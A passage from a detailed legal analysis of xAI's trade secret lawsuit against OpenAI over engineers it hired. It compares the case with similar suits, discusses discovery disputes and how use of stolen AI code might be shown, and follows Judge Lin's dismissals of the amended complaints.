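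California's courts reject the theory. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the lock maker Schlage tried to stop Whyte, its vice president of sales, from taking a similar job at a competitor, Kwikset. The California Court of Appeal refused. Tishler explains that the court thought the theory would in effect turn an employment agreement into a noncompete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor. California has treated most noncompetes as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Whyte had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, so an injunction would have imposed a restriction he had never agreed to.

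A trade secret owner in California can still get an injunction against threatened misappropriation, but it needs evidence of a threat, and the employee's knowledge of the secrets isn't enough. For example, the owner could show that the employee kept the files and talked about using them.

Tishler pairs *Whyte* with *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel*, her source for the rule on mere possession. Silvaco, which made circuit-design software, said that another software company had built Silvaco's secret source code into its own program. It then sued Intel for running that program. The court held that Intel, which had never seen the source code, was not using it, just as someone who eats a pie is not using the recipe. xAI's situation was different, because if Fraiture had put xAI's code on OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's engineers could have read it. *Silvaco* therefore supports the general requirement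 of use, but it would not have helped OpenAI much if xAI had been able to show that the code had reached OpenAI's systems.

The DTSA does not let plaintiffs avoid California's position. It forbids injunctions that bar people from jobs because of what they know, or that conflict with a state law against restraints on working in a lawful profession. These limits apply only to injunctions, and Lin did not consider one because xAI's claim failed under the definition of misappropriation, which does not cover the likelihood of future use.

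OpenAI's lawyers cited two decisions from Lin's district to show how firmly judges there reject inevitable disclosure claims. In *UCAR Technology v. Yan Li* (2017), a judge struck inevitable disclosure allegations from a complaint against former employees who had started a company "in the exact technology space" they had worked in before. By the lawyers' account, the judge in *Valeo v. NVIDIA* (2025) refused to infer inevitable disclosure even though an employee had taken a document from the old employer.

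A federal judge in Chicago reached a very different result in *Molon Motor and Coil v. Nidec Motor* (2017). Molon sued Nidec, a competitor, under the DTSA and Illinois law, alleging that Molon's head of quality control had copied confidential files to a personal drive and then joined Nidec. Nidec asked the judge to dismiss the trade secret claims because Molon had not alleged that Nidec had used the files. The judge refused, inferring from the competition between the companies and the similarity of the jobs that the employee would disclose the secrets. Molon's allegations are very close to what xAI said about Fraiture, apart from the alleged deletion, so xAI might have reached discovery if it had been able to sue in Illinois.

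### Three similar cases

Judges in Lin's district had ruled on comparable claims against new employers in three recent cases. Flexport, a logistics company, sued Freightmate AI, a start-up that two former Flexport employees had founded. Apple sued Rivos, a chip start-up that had hired nearly 50 Apple employees. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, a company sued a former employee and the competitor he had joined.

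The table's details about Rivos, Alert Enterprise and Flexport are all allegations. Those about Rivos come from the order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (2023). Those about Alert Enterprise come from OpenAI's motion. Those about Flexport come from the motion, supplemented by the complaint as quoted in FreightWaves' *Flexport lawsuit accuses Freightmate AI of copyright infringement*.

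| | xAI v. OpenAI | Flexport v. Freightmate | Alert Enterprise v. Rana | Apple v. Rivos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What employees took | Source code, a meeting recording | Source code, tens of thousands of documents | Thousands of files | Chip designs, source code |
| Whether they joined the new company | Fraiture did; Li did not | Yes, as founders | Yes | Yes |
| Whether they still had the files there | Fraiture had allegedly deleted them | Yes | He had not returned them before starting | Some did |
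| What the new company did | Its recruiter messaged both engineers on Signal | Its founders took the files themselves | Its chief executive met the employee repeatedly before he resigned | Its chief executive told recruits not to keep Apple's files |
| Sign of use at the new company | None that Lin accepted | A similar product within weeks | None that the judge accepted | Not enough to hold Rivos responsible |
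| Claim against the new company | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed | Dismissed, with a chance to refile |

Apple and Alert Enterprise both alleged large transfers and lost, so the amount of material taken does not explain the results. According to OpenAI's motion, Lin relied on Freightmate's later launch of a "product containing functionality similar to the allegedly stolen source code" when letting Flexport's claim proceed. Freightmate denied using anything of Flexport's, and Revill, in *Freightmate AI seeks dismissal of Flexport copyright lawsuit*, quotes its claim that none of the work behind the product dated from the founders' time at Flexport. Lin could let the claim proceed without deciding who was right.

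Lin was also skeptical of Flexport's claims at first. *Judge casts doubt on Flexport's US trade secrets claim against AI rival* (Dinzeo, 2025) reported that at a hearing in June 2025 she questioned how shipping documents that had gone into ChatGPT could be trade secrets, and said Flexport might need to explain better how anyone had misused its data. Five weeks later, she found Flexport's allegations of use sufficient.

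OpenAI's lawyers left out another difference that helps their client. The people accused of taking Flexport's files were running Freightmate, whereas Fraiture was a new engineer at a company with thousands of employees. Flexport even alleged that one of them, Zhao, was already a co-founder of Freightmate when he downloaded the source code, so he may have met the condition on timing. Fraiture was still on xAI's payroll when he allegedly copied the code.

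The facts in *Alert Enterprise* were worse for the new employer than those in xAI's case. The employee had allegedly erased the evidence of his downloads, and the competitor would not confirm that it had screened or investigated him. The judge in that case still found nothing to suggest that he "took, used, or disclosed" the secrets after joining. OpenAI had an interest in describing the decision this way, but Lin cited it on the same point when she discussed Fraiture in her notice. If an employee's failure to return files did not make it plausible that the secrets were used, an employee's alleged deletion of the files was unlikely to do so.

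Apple came closer than xAI to showing that its files had reached the new employer. Rivos acknowledged that some former Apple employees' folders had synced automatically to its devices, and its chief executive confirmed that the company had found that those employees had "at least some relevant information". One engineer allegedly moved 390 gigabytes from his work computer to a personal drive after accepting Rivos's offer, though more than half was personal photos and videos.

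Judge Edward Davila nevertheless dismissed the trade secret claim against Rivos. According to Proskauer's *Trade Secret Wars Continue with Tech Companies Battling for Talent*, he found that Apple had not adequately alleged how the employees' acts could count as Rivos's own, or how Rivos had ratified them. Employment Law Worldview's *Apple v Rivos lessons for companies facing claims of trade secret theft* also concludes from the case that it is not enough for a company to know that its new employees have confidential information. Davila also dismissed the trade secret claims against two of the employees, and Li could cite that dismissal in his own case.

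Davila noted that Apple itself had alleged that Rivos's chief executive told recruits not to keep Apple's confidential information. Such an instruction is good evidence that a company did not encourage or approve of the taking. But under Lin's rule that an employer can be liable for something it has forbidden, the instruction would not excuse the company if an employee ignored it and used the files at work.

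Fortune (2023) reported that Apple was allowed to file a revised complaint. Rivos countersued, accusing Apple of using the same "playbook" it had used against another chip start-up, Nuvia. Apple and Rivos settled in 2024, so Davila never ruled on whether Apple could have tied the files to Rivos's chips.

xAI would have found it hard to copy Flexport's approach. Freightmate was a new company, so when it launched a similar product within weeks, it was reasonable to ask how it had managed to do so. OpenAI had been running ChatGPT for almost three years when Fraiture arrived, and it improved its models regularly. Another improvement that autumn would not have suggested that it was using xAI's code. xAI needed a more specific resemblance, such as an unusual way of dividing work among GPUs that OpenAI adopted soon after Fraiture joined, and OpenAI's customers can't see how it does that.

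## How xAI could have obtained evidence from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's code would show a resemblance of that kind, and Chen's Signal messages, if she kept them, might show what she wanted from Li. xAI needed discovery to demand the code or the messages. It could be sure of getting discovery only if its complaint already contained facts about OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI held most of those facts.

At the hearing on 3 February 2026, xAI's lawyers argued that they would not have evidence of OpenAI urging the engineers to steal until discovery, and that their theory was plausible enough without it, the Daily Journal reported. Lin ruled in her February order that the allegations fell short even when read in xAI's favor. She had little choice, because in *Iqbal*, one of the two cases behind the plausibility standard, the Supreme Court had already refused to allow discovery for a plaintiff "armed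 with nothing more than conclusions". xAI could argue that it had more than conclusions, but a trial judge could not waive that requirement just because OpenAI held the evidence.

### The dispute over pausing discovery

Federal rules do not automatically stop discovery when a defendant moves to dismiss. xAI could therefore hope to get some of OpenAI's documents while the motion was pending and use them in a better complaint. But in mid-January Lin said she was leaning toward staying discovery until she had heard the motion, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026). Whether or not she ordered the stay, discovery had probably not produced much less than three weeks later, because xAI's lawyers were still talking about it as something in the future.

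Lin also planned to set a deadline after which xAI could not claim more trade secrets. She said she had seen judges manage patent lawsuits this way and hoped to do the same in algorithm-theft cases, which are becoming more common.

Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no document that sets out what its owner claims. An owner can therefore describe its secrets loosely, look through a competitor's files, and then say that whatever it finds there was its secret all along. A deadline forces the owner to commit to a description of its secrets. This would have mattered for xAI because its list of secrets was very broad.

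Lin would have relied on her general power to manage the case. California law makes a plaintiff identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before discovery on them begins, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025) that the DTSA does not. A deadline partway through discovery is probably compatible with that decision. The deadline would have protected OpenAI from shifting accusations, but a precise list of secrets would not have helped xAI with its main problem, which was showing that OpenAI took any of them.

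### The refused six-month pause

After the February dismissal, xAI had three weeks to file a new complaint. Instead, it asked Lin to pause the case for six months so it could investigate and strengthen its claims. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees. OpenAI had some reason to worry, because a pause would not have given xAI any of OpenAI's documents. The obvious people to press for information were the engineers who had left, including some whom xAI had not accused of anything. But any competent lawyer investigating the case would want to talk to them.

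Lin refused on 9 March and left the 17 March deadline in place. Her reason, that xAI should have investigated before it sued, is hard to fault. Lawyers who sign a federal complaint must first make a reasonable inquiry into the facts. The DTSA also gives an owner three years to sue after it discovers, or should have discovered, the misappropriation. xAI sued OpenAI about six weeks after it found out about Li's upload. It could have spent another year looking for evidence and still sued in time.

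Waiting could have hurt xAI. People delete messages, companies overwrite logs, and if OpenAI was using xAI's code, it would have continued. But by March xAI had already had more than five months since filing the suit, and a pause would have left OpenAI publicly accused without a valid complaint.

### Evidence through the case against Li

xAI had another possible route. In September 2025 Lin had allowed it to start seeking evidence from third parties in its suit against Li, and OpenAI was a third party there. A litigant can subpoena an outsider's documents if they bear on the existing claims, without having any claim against the outsider. Whether Li had shown xAI's code to anyone clearly bore on the claims against him. xAI could have asked OpenAI for his interview materials, his messages with Chen and any record of what his cloud account had passed to ChatGPT.

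Belanger raised the possibility that the Li case would produce evidence against OpenAI, but did not mention subpoenaing OpenAI. If xAI never tried to do so, its complaint that it could learn nothing without discovery is less persuasive. A subpoena would have had limits, since OpenAI could have objected that xAI was using one case to build another, and xAI had less reason to ask about Fraiture or the finance executive in a suit against Li.

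The FBI may hold better evidence than xAI could have obtained from OpenAI. One of the phones agents seized from Li may contain whatever he wrote just before Chen's "nw!" message. Investigators do not usually share such material with a private company while a case is open. xAI might see it only if prosecutors charge Li and use it in court.

### Why the theft would not show in a chatbot's answers

xAI's other option was to find signs of use from the outside, which is often possible in an ordinary trade secrets case. If a salesman takes a customer list to a competitor, the customers start getting calls. Tishler, in her essay on AI cases for Beck Reed Riden, argues that such signs are much harder to find when the stolen information goes into an AI model.

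Suppose an engineer brings a competitor a secret method that cuts the cost of training a model by a tenth. The competitor spends less on its next model, or spends the same and gets a slightly better one. No one could identify the method from the chatbot's answers. Stolen inference code would be a little more visible because the answers might arrive faster, but new chips or a smaller model could have the same effect.

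Tishler adds that even the builders of these systems do not understand them. She quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in May 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tishler asks how a plaintiff can allege that a particular stolen file contributed to a particular capability if the builders cannot explain how particular inputs affect a model. In support, she cites the law professor Camilla Hrdy's article *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025), which discusses an earlier scholar's view that AI inventions are "even more difficult to reverse engineer" than ordinary software.

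This argument conflates whether anyone can interpret a model with whether a company copied code. Altman and Amodei were talking about interpretability, which concerns how the billions of numbers inside a trained model turn a question into an answer. Training produces those numbers, and nobody chooses them individually. The code that runs the training is ordinary software, which engineers keep in repositories that record who added each line and when. Company systems also usually log who uploaded or opened a file. A company that cannot explain why its model gave a certain answer could therefore still look up who wrote the program that fed the model its data.

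With access to OpenAI's repositories, an expert could search for passages that match xAI's code and check whether Fraiture's account had added any of them. A shared misspelling in a programmer's comment would be hard to explain without copying. If Fraiture had rewritten a method from memory, the code might not match, but OpenAI's records could still include a message proposing the idea or notes from the first experiment. xAI could look for all of this evidence without understanding the finished model.

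xAI would not necessarily need to show that OpenAI's model had improved, because the test under the DTSA is whether the defendant used the secret. An engineer who runs stolen code in an experiment has probably used it, even if the experiment fails. Studying the model's inner workings might matter more when a court works out how much OpenAI gained, but OpenAI's spending records, or a comparison of training runs with and without the method, would still be more useful.

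Stolen training data, by contrast, could sometimes be detected from a model's output, because models sometimes repeat passages they were trained on, and an owner can plant distinctive text in its files to catch this. But Tishler's list of the categories of secrets in xAI's amended complaint does not include training data.

The main obstacle for xAI was therefore access to OpenAI's records, a problem that predates AI. A chemical company has much the same problem when a competitor uses a stolen process inside its factory. AI makes the problem worse because the product reveals so little about how it was made, but it does not make the theft untraceable once someone can look inside the company.

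Tishler also cites the law professor John Villasenor, who wrote in 2024 that a plaintiff cannot admit it does not know how an AI algorithm works and then claim that whatever the algorithm does is a trade secret. xAI could avoid this problem for its code and training methods, because it could describe them exactly without explaining how Grok produces an answer.

### Outside evidence in earlier cases

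Tishler describes several cases in which courts accepted signs of use that the plaintiff could see for itself. In two of them, *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics* (2021) and *Yeiser Research & Development v. Teknor Apex* (2017), the defendant released a product it had not previously shown it could make. OpenAI had been building language models for years before xAI existed, so xAI could not make that argument about OpenAI's models in general.

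In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), WeRide, a self-driving car company, alleged that its former chief executive and its head of hardware technology had copied its source code and founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities that, according to WeRide's expert, it could not have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar at the front center of the car's roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors used the front bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert testified that WeRide's code would only be useful with the radar in that spot. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which normally requires a plaintiff to show much more than a plausible claim.

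The argument about speed, like Flexport's evidence against Freightmate, works best against a new company. In AI, it might succeed against a small start-up that matched a leading model within weeks of hiring someone from the company that made it.

The radar is the more useful precedent for xAI, because it was a specific and unusual choice that made sense only with the stolen code. Data centers might offer similar evidence, since their builders need permits and power connections, and anyone can photograph a site from the air. If the finance executive had taken xAI's construction methods to OpenAI, outsiders could have seen OpenAI's building times fall sharply or noticed an odd cooling layout copied from xAI. But a shared layout might have come from contractors or suppliers, who work for several AI companies.

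In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the maker of the design program AutoCAD accused a competitor of building a product from its code. Autodesk alleged that the competitor's products had "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs" that only wholesale copying could have introduced. The judge refused to dismiss the trade secret claims. Shared bugs are strong evidence of copying because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same series of mistakes, even though they can easily arrive at the same good design.

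Autodesk could find the bugs by running its competitor's program, but ChatGPT users receive only the output of software running on OpenAI's servers, and a bug in the training code may not show up in that output. Tokenization is a partial exception. OpenAI charges developers by the token and reports the count, so an outsider can test how its models split text. If OpenAI had adopted a peculiar vocabulary of tokens from Grok, xAI could have found out without a lawsuit. Its trade secrets claim would still have had to rely on something it had kept private, because it had already published the tokenizers of some older Grok models.

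Shared quirks in chatbots' answers are weaker evidence than shared bugs. In December 2023, Grok refused a user's request on the ground that it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. That explanation is believable, and OpenAI could offer the same one if ChatGPT began to sound like Grok.

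*3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022) depended partly on patent filings, according to Tishler. If a company hires a competitor's engineer and then applies for a patent in the area of the competitor's secrets, the application can suggest that the company used those secrets. Unlike a chatbot, the application also gives a date and names the inventors.

However, the US patent office generally keeps applications confidential for 18 months. If OpenAI had applied for a patent on the day Fraiture started, 2 September 2025, the application would normally have become public around March 2027, a year after xAI's deadline for its new complaint. Even the six-month pause would not have been long enough. An AI company also has a good reason not to patent a training method, whether it stole or invented it, because competitors could learn the method from the published application. Patent filings are therefore likely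 to reveal theft only when a company is careless.

The three cases gave xAI a realistic way to look for evidence about data centers and tokenization, but very little help with the training and inference code that Li and Fraiture allegedly took. Tishler advises trade secret owners to have experts study a competitor's products, papers and patents before they sue. She admits that in AI cases, circumstantial evidence alone may not be enough to determine whether a secret was used. She sees the investigation as a way to find enough evidence to state a plausible claim and reach discovery.

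### Whether plaintiffs should get evidence earlier

The best argument for a lower bar is that the current one rewards thieves who are careful about how they ask for secrets and how they use them. A company that copies its competitor's bugs will face discovery, but one that uses stolen code only on its own servers, where AI companies do much of their most valuable work, may never have to answer a question about it. xAI argues on appeal that Lin set the bar too high.

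Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, but usually only after a case is under way. In 2020 the judge in *WeRide* ruled against AllRide without a trial as a penalty for destroying emails and other evidence. WeRide was able to pursue the case to that point because AllRide had shown its cars in public.

The first argument for the present bar concerns how xAI would use the access. In a separate antitrust suit, xAI and the social network X accuse Apple and OpenAI of unfairly making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system. They asked for OpenAI's source code, saying they needed it to show that Apple could have integrated Grok too. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused in January 2026, writing in his *Order* (2026) that the code "certainly would be of great interest" to xAI and X but was not relevant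 to their claims. Even if it had been relevant, he would have required them to try less sensitive sources first. OpenAI had already produced technical documents about the relevant interfaces and had offered to give up any argument that its source code made integrating Grok infeasible.

A company would understandably not want a competitor to obtain its source code by alleging that a few new hires had brought files with them. Discovery is a burden even when the code is withheld. The Texas case was less than five months old and already had more than 135 docket entries, with "countless discovery disputes". But Ray's ruling weakens the argument for denying plaintiffs discovery altogether, because it shows that a judge can allow discovery and still refuse the most intrusive request. A trade secrets plaintiff would have a stronger claim to see the code, since copying would be the central issue,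 but a judge could allow only outside experts to see it.

Hiring is harder to protect with that kind of restriction. If hiring a competitor's engineer could lead to a search of a company's messages and repositories, companies would be warier of hiring from competitors, and honest engineers would find it harder to change jobs. California refuses to enforce noncompetes to keep workers free to change jobs. The engineers would also face depositions and searches of their own devices, even if they had taken nothing.

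The DTSA's bad-faith rule, which can make a plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees, does little to discourage weak suits. Tishler's survey of the case law for Beck Reed Riden shows that defendants rarely win such awards. Most courts require proof both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive. She notes that the Ninth Circuit reversed a fee award in *RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry* (2019) because even a meritless claim does not justify one without evidence of an improper motive or deliberate abuse. A large company can afford the risk anyway, since the roughly $1 million that OpenAI wants is a small price for seeing a major competitor's records.

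### The early discovery Apple obtained from OpenAI

A judge does not have to choose between refusing all discovery and opening a company's files. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan, over trade secrets about consumer devices. Three months later Judge Edward Davila, who had dismissed Apple's claim against Rivos in 2023, gave Apple part of the early discovery it wanted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) sets out the terms of his order:

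| Apple's request | Davila's ruling |
|---|---|
| Copies of devices that the defendants' experts had already made | Granted |
| Guides, scripts and presentations used in interviewing Apple staff for OpenAI's hardware group | Granted |
| Liu's messages with a third person, Alyssa Peng, since January 2026 | Granted |
| Depositions of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
| All research on metal finishes, power management and batteries | Refused at this stage |
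| Anything involving "Apple Originated Information" | Postponed until Apple defined the term |

OpenAI and the other defendants objected that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. Davila called this objection "not entirely frivolous" but noted that Apple had already given them a preliminary list of its secrets. He also shared Apple's concern that logs and metadata might disappear, calling it "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that at the end of October OpenAI had to hand over more information about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools.

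Apple had more specific evidence than xAI, which could not say what any of its former employees had done with a file at OpenAI. Apple's expert had concluded that Liu used one of Apple's secret files in March 2026, and that Liu later told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored". The defendants dispute the expert's findings and say Apple does not argue that either of them deleted anything. Davila did not decide who was right.

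Similar discovery in xAI's case could have been very narrow. Chen's messages with Li and Fraiture from July 2025 would fill a few pages and would probably settle what "nw!" meant. A neutral expert could also have searched OpenAI's repositories for exact copies of xAI's files and reported only the matches, so that xAI never saw the rest of the code. This search would miss anything an engineer had rewritten, so finding no matches would not prove that OpenAI was innocent.

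The case for an exception to the present bar is stronger for the messages. xAI knew who had sent them, when, and on which app, and reading them would not have exposed any of OpenAI's technology. A judge could allow this limited access when a plaintiff has good evidence of a theft and can point to a specific record likely to show whether the new employer was involved. The present bar makes more sense for OpenAI's source code, because xAI had no particular reason to think its own code was in it.

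## The second complaint, the final dismissal and the appeal

xAI had to write its second amended complaint in March 2026 without the six-month pause it had asked for, and apparently without any documents from inside OpenAI. It built the new version around Li's recruitment. The original suit had been a broader accusation about source code and other information leaving with several employees, but now xAI concentrated on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, as Claims Journal reported.

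This was a sensible choice, because Lin had objected in February that xAI described its former employees' conduct but almost none of OpenAI's. The copied code would not show what OpenAI had done, since Li never started there and Fraiture had apparently deleted his files. In an interview, OpenAI's own staff would have questioned an engineer who owed xAI a duty of secrecy and listened to his answers.

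### What xAI dropped, kept and added

xAI kept its general accusation that OpenAI had poached its engineers in order to get its secrets, and it was still making that accusation on appeal in August. It is less clear what happened to the unfair competition claim. OpenAI's law firm refers only to "trade secret claims" in its announcement of the result, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MTO Secures Dismissal of Trade Secret Claims Against OpenAI* (2026), so xAI may have dropped the state claim. It would have lost little by doing so, since the claim depended on the same alleged misappropriation. Fraiture and the five employees whom xAI had accused of little or nothing also seem to have faded from the case.

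OpenAI moved to dismiss again on 31 March. Its lawyers wrote that the amended complaint focused on Li and the finance executive "and not on OpenAI's conduct", according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim* (2026). That was a little unfair, because the questions OpenAI's staff asked a candidate are OpenAI's conduct, but that conduct looked ordinary, which was a problem for xAI.

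xAI made three main additions about Li:

- OpenAI had asked him about his past projects and considered where in the company he would fit best.
- OpenAI had a motive for wanting his answers. xAI said OpenAI knew that its forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" with Grok 4, released in July 2025, on complex reasoning. It also said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood.
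- Li had made a set of slides. The words "confidential material" appeared on the first one, and an xAI employee said that later slides contained trade secrets.

Post-training is the work developers do on a model after its initial training on a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, one method of post-training, the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever produced good answers. Both were important to the reasoning models of 2025, so OpenAI was plausibly interested in an engineer who had worked on them at xAI.

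But the same interest would explain an honest job offer, since a company that is behind in reinforcement learning will want to hire people who are good at it. The timing doesn't help xAI much either. The forthcoming update was presumably GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, less than four weeks after 13 July, the date xAI gave for Li's presentation. Anything Li said then would have come very late for that model, though it could have been useful for later ones.

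The new emphasis also fits poorly with xAI's original account. In September 2025 xAI had alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation and held back an offer until Li took the source code. It would be odd for OpenAI to be dissatisfied with a presentation that had just given it the techniques it was missing. xAI could answer that OpenAI had learned enough from the presentation to want more.

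### Whether the presentation took place

In October 2025 OpenAI flatly denied that Li gave any such presentation, and it doesn't seem to have changed its position. In its final brief on the motion, filed on 21 April 2026, it argued that xAI was relying on speculation and on implausible allegations about the presentation, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing* (2026). xAI was still making those allegations only "on information and belief".

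OpenAI called the allegations implausible, which is not quite the same as denying that the presentation happened. But on a motion to dismiss, it had to argue as if xAI's facts were true, so its lawyers had little reason to repeat the denial. After the June ruling, OpenAI said publicly that Li had never worked for the company and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets. Both statements could be true whether or not the presentation happened.

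OpenAI's denial may also be narrower than it sounds. Li signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI while he was applying, according to heise's *AI secrets*, and a company is unlikely to offer a senior engineer a job without talking to him about his work. So OpenAI may well have interviewed Li without a formal presentation, and he could have revealed secrets in conversation just as easily. Li has denied wrongdoing.

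By xAI's dates, Li was still a candidate on 13 July, and OpenAI made its offer 15 days later. He was also still working for xAI, so disclosing anything secret would have breached his duty to his current employer. Some press reports confuse his status at the time. Bloomberg Law wrote of OpenAI asking a "new hire" about past work, and The Next Web called him a newly hired employee.

### Why asking about past work was not encouragement

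Lin dismissed the second amended complaint on 15 June. She treated the questions about Li's projects and the discussion of where he would fit as routine parts of hiring, from which one could not infer that OpenAI had pushed Li to leak anything. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

Lin's reasoning depends on whether a candidate can answer a question without revealing secrets. Li could have told an interviewer that he worked on Grok's post-training, how he had divided his time, and what kind of problem he wanted to work on next. He could also have discussed the published literature or his doctoral research at Stanford, which he had finished the year before. An interviewer who asked him exactly how xAI had set up the rewards in Grok 4's training would have been asking for secrets. xAI does not seem to have alleged that anyone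 asked such a question, and Lin's reasoning would not obviously protect an employer that did.

xAI did have a serious reply available. Li had spent the previous 17 months on Grok, at a company that publishes little about how it trains its models, and Grok 4 had come out that same month. Almost anything substantial he could say about his recent work would have touched on confidential methods. OpenAI's engineers would have known that, so an open invitation to describe his projects was, in practice, an invitation to describe xAI's secrets.

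This argument is too broad, though, because it applies to nearly every AI engineer who interviews at a competing laboratory, including the people xAI hired from OpenAI and Google. If it were right, companies couldn't safely ask experienced candidates about much beyond their education. Lin's approach lets the candidate decide what he can say, which seems reasonable because he knows what he promised to keep secret and the interviewer usually doesn't.

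Employers could still do more to help candidates avoid disclosing confidential information. New hires at OpenAI promise not to bring in such information, but they make that promise only when they join, so it would not have covered Li's interview. A warning at the start of each interview would be easy to give and would make an accusation like xAI's harder to sustain.

### The slides and the word "confidential"

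OpenAI could have been liable even without encouraging Li, if Li had revealed a trade secret and OpenAI's staff knew, or had reason to know, that it was one. xAI's allegations on this point were more concrete than those in its earlier complaints because xAI could point to actual slides.

But according to heise, xAI did not allege that Li had shown those slides to OpenAI at any point in the application process. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) similarly reports a finding that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed trade secrets in the presentation. xAI seems to have alleged that there was a presentation and that there were slides with secrets in them, without connecting the two.

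This gap is surprising and probably the most damaging one in the complaint. An email to a recruiter with the file attached would have closed it, and a calendar entry for the interview on the day Li last edited the slides might have too. xAI had seen at least some of Li's email and had held two of his laptops, but perhaps it found no such evidence. An engineer about to change jobs might also make slides about his work for an internal meeting or an interview with a different company.

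Lin also found that, even if Li had used the slides, the words "confidential material" would not have given OpenAI reason to know that they contained trade secrets. The label might have referred to the nondisclosure agreement that Li had signed with OpenAI, or it might have meant that the slides contained internal xAI information too minor to count as a trade secret. A company's internal team structure, for example, can be confidential without having the independent economic value that the DTSA requires.

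This part of the ruling is more open to challenge. The people in the room were apparently engineers, who could recognize an unpublished training method more easily than a recruiter could. The DTSA also requires only that they had "reason to know", and at this stage a judge is supposed to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. If a competitor's engineer showed a slide marked confidential and then explained how the competitor's newest model learned to reason, an expert would have at least some reason to wonder whether the engineer was allowed to share that information.

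In her June order, Lin quoted *Century Aluminum*, the Ninth Circuit decision under which a plaintiff cannot rely on facts that fit two competing explanations when only one can be true. The label does not fit that pattern perfectly, because a slide could be confidential under Li's agreement with OpenAI and also contain xAI's trade secrets. But the label alone doesn't show whose information it refers to or how sensitive that information is, and it matters only if Li showed the slides.

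### Passive receipt

Lin also found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, and that passive receipt is not misappropriation under the DTSA. Under this reasoning, heise explains, OpenAI would not have been liable even if it had known that Li had obtained xAI's secrets unlawfully and was making them available. OpenAI would have had to actively acquire the secrets, use them or disclose them, and xAI had not alleged that it did.

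Taken at face value, this rule means that an interviewer could listen to a talk he knew was full of stolen secrets, and his company would have done nothing wrong until somebody acted on what he had heard.

The rule has some support in California law. In *Silvaco*, the source of the principle that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, the state appeals court also thought that the word "acquire" implied some effort to get hold of a thing. On that reading, a person who passively receives a secret, and neither uses nor discloses it, has not acquired it. This protects people who open an email from a stranger and find someone else's secret formula inside.

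*Silvaco* interpreted California's trade secrets statute, however, and xAI sued under the federal one. The two define misappropriation in nearly the same words, and in *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020) the Ninth Circuit noted that courts analyze claims under them together. But the Ninth Circuit does not apply every California rule to federal claims. In *Quintara*, it held that a plaintiff suing under the DTSA does not have to identify its secrets before discovery, as California law requires.

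xAI also has an argument from the text of the DTSA. The acquisition branch requires knowledge but doesn't mention effort. Elsewhere, the definition refers to a secret "acquired by accident or mistake", which suggests that someone can acquire a secret without trying to. But *Silvaco* reached its reading of the California statute despite very similar language there about accident and mistake.

An interview is also a poor example of passive receipt, because the company arranges it, chooses who attends, and asks the questions. Unlike someone who opens an unexpected email, an interviewer who realizes that a candidate is disclosing a competitor's secrets can stop him. It would be strange to call the interviewer passive if he knows what he is hearing and asks the candidate to go on. Lin's conclusion is easier to accept on the facts xAI alleged, because xAI had not plausibly shown that anyone at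 OpenAI knew secrets were being disclosed.

### Why Lin refused another amendment

Federal judges normally let plaintiffs amend their complaints freely. They can refuse when the plaintiff has repeatedly failed to fix the same faults, or when amending would be futile because the new complaint would also fail. Lin gave both reasons, writing that xAI had "failed to cure the deficiencies" of the earlier complaint, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026), and that continuing would be "futile".

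The February order had left xAI several ways forward. Writing about that order for Beck Reed Riden, Tishler noted that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received any of the secrets, built them into its systems, or made Li's or Fraiture's job depend on handing them over. A well-supported allegation of any of these could have changed the outcome. In March, xAI used Li's slides to try to show that OpenAI had received secrets, but it did not show that anyone there had seen the slides. It seems to have added little on the other two points. Its new material about OpenAI's questions concerned encouragement instead, which Lin had refused in February to infer from ordinary recruiting.

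xAI again asked for six months before filing another version. This time it argued that its case against Li might produce evidence against OpenAI in the meantime. Lin gave the same answer as in March, that xAI should have had its evidence before it sued.

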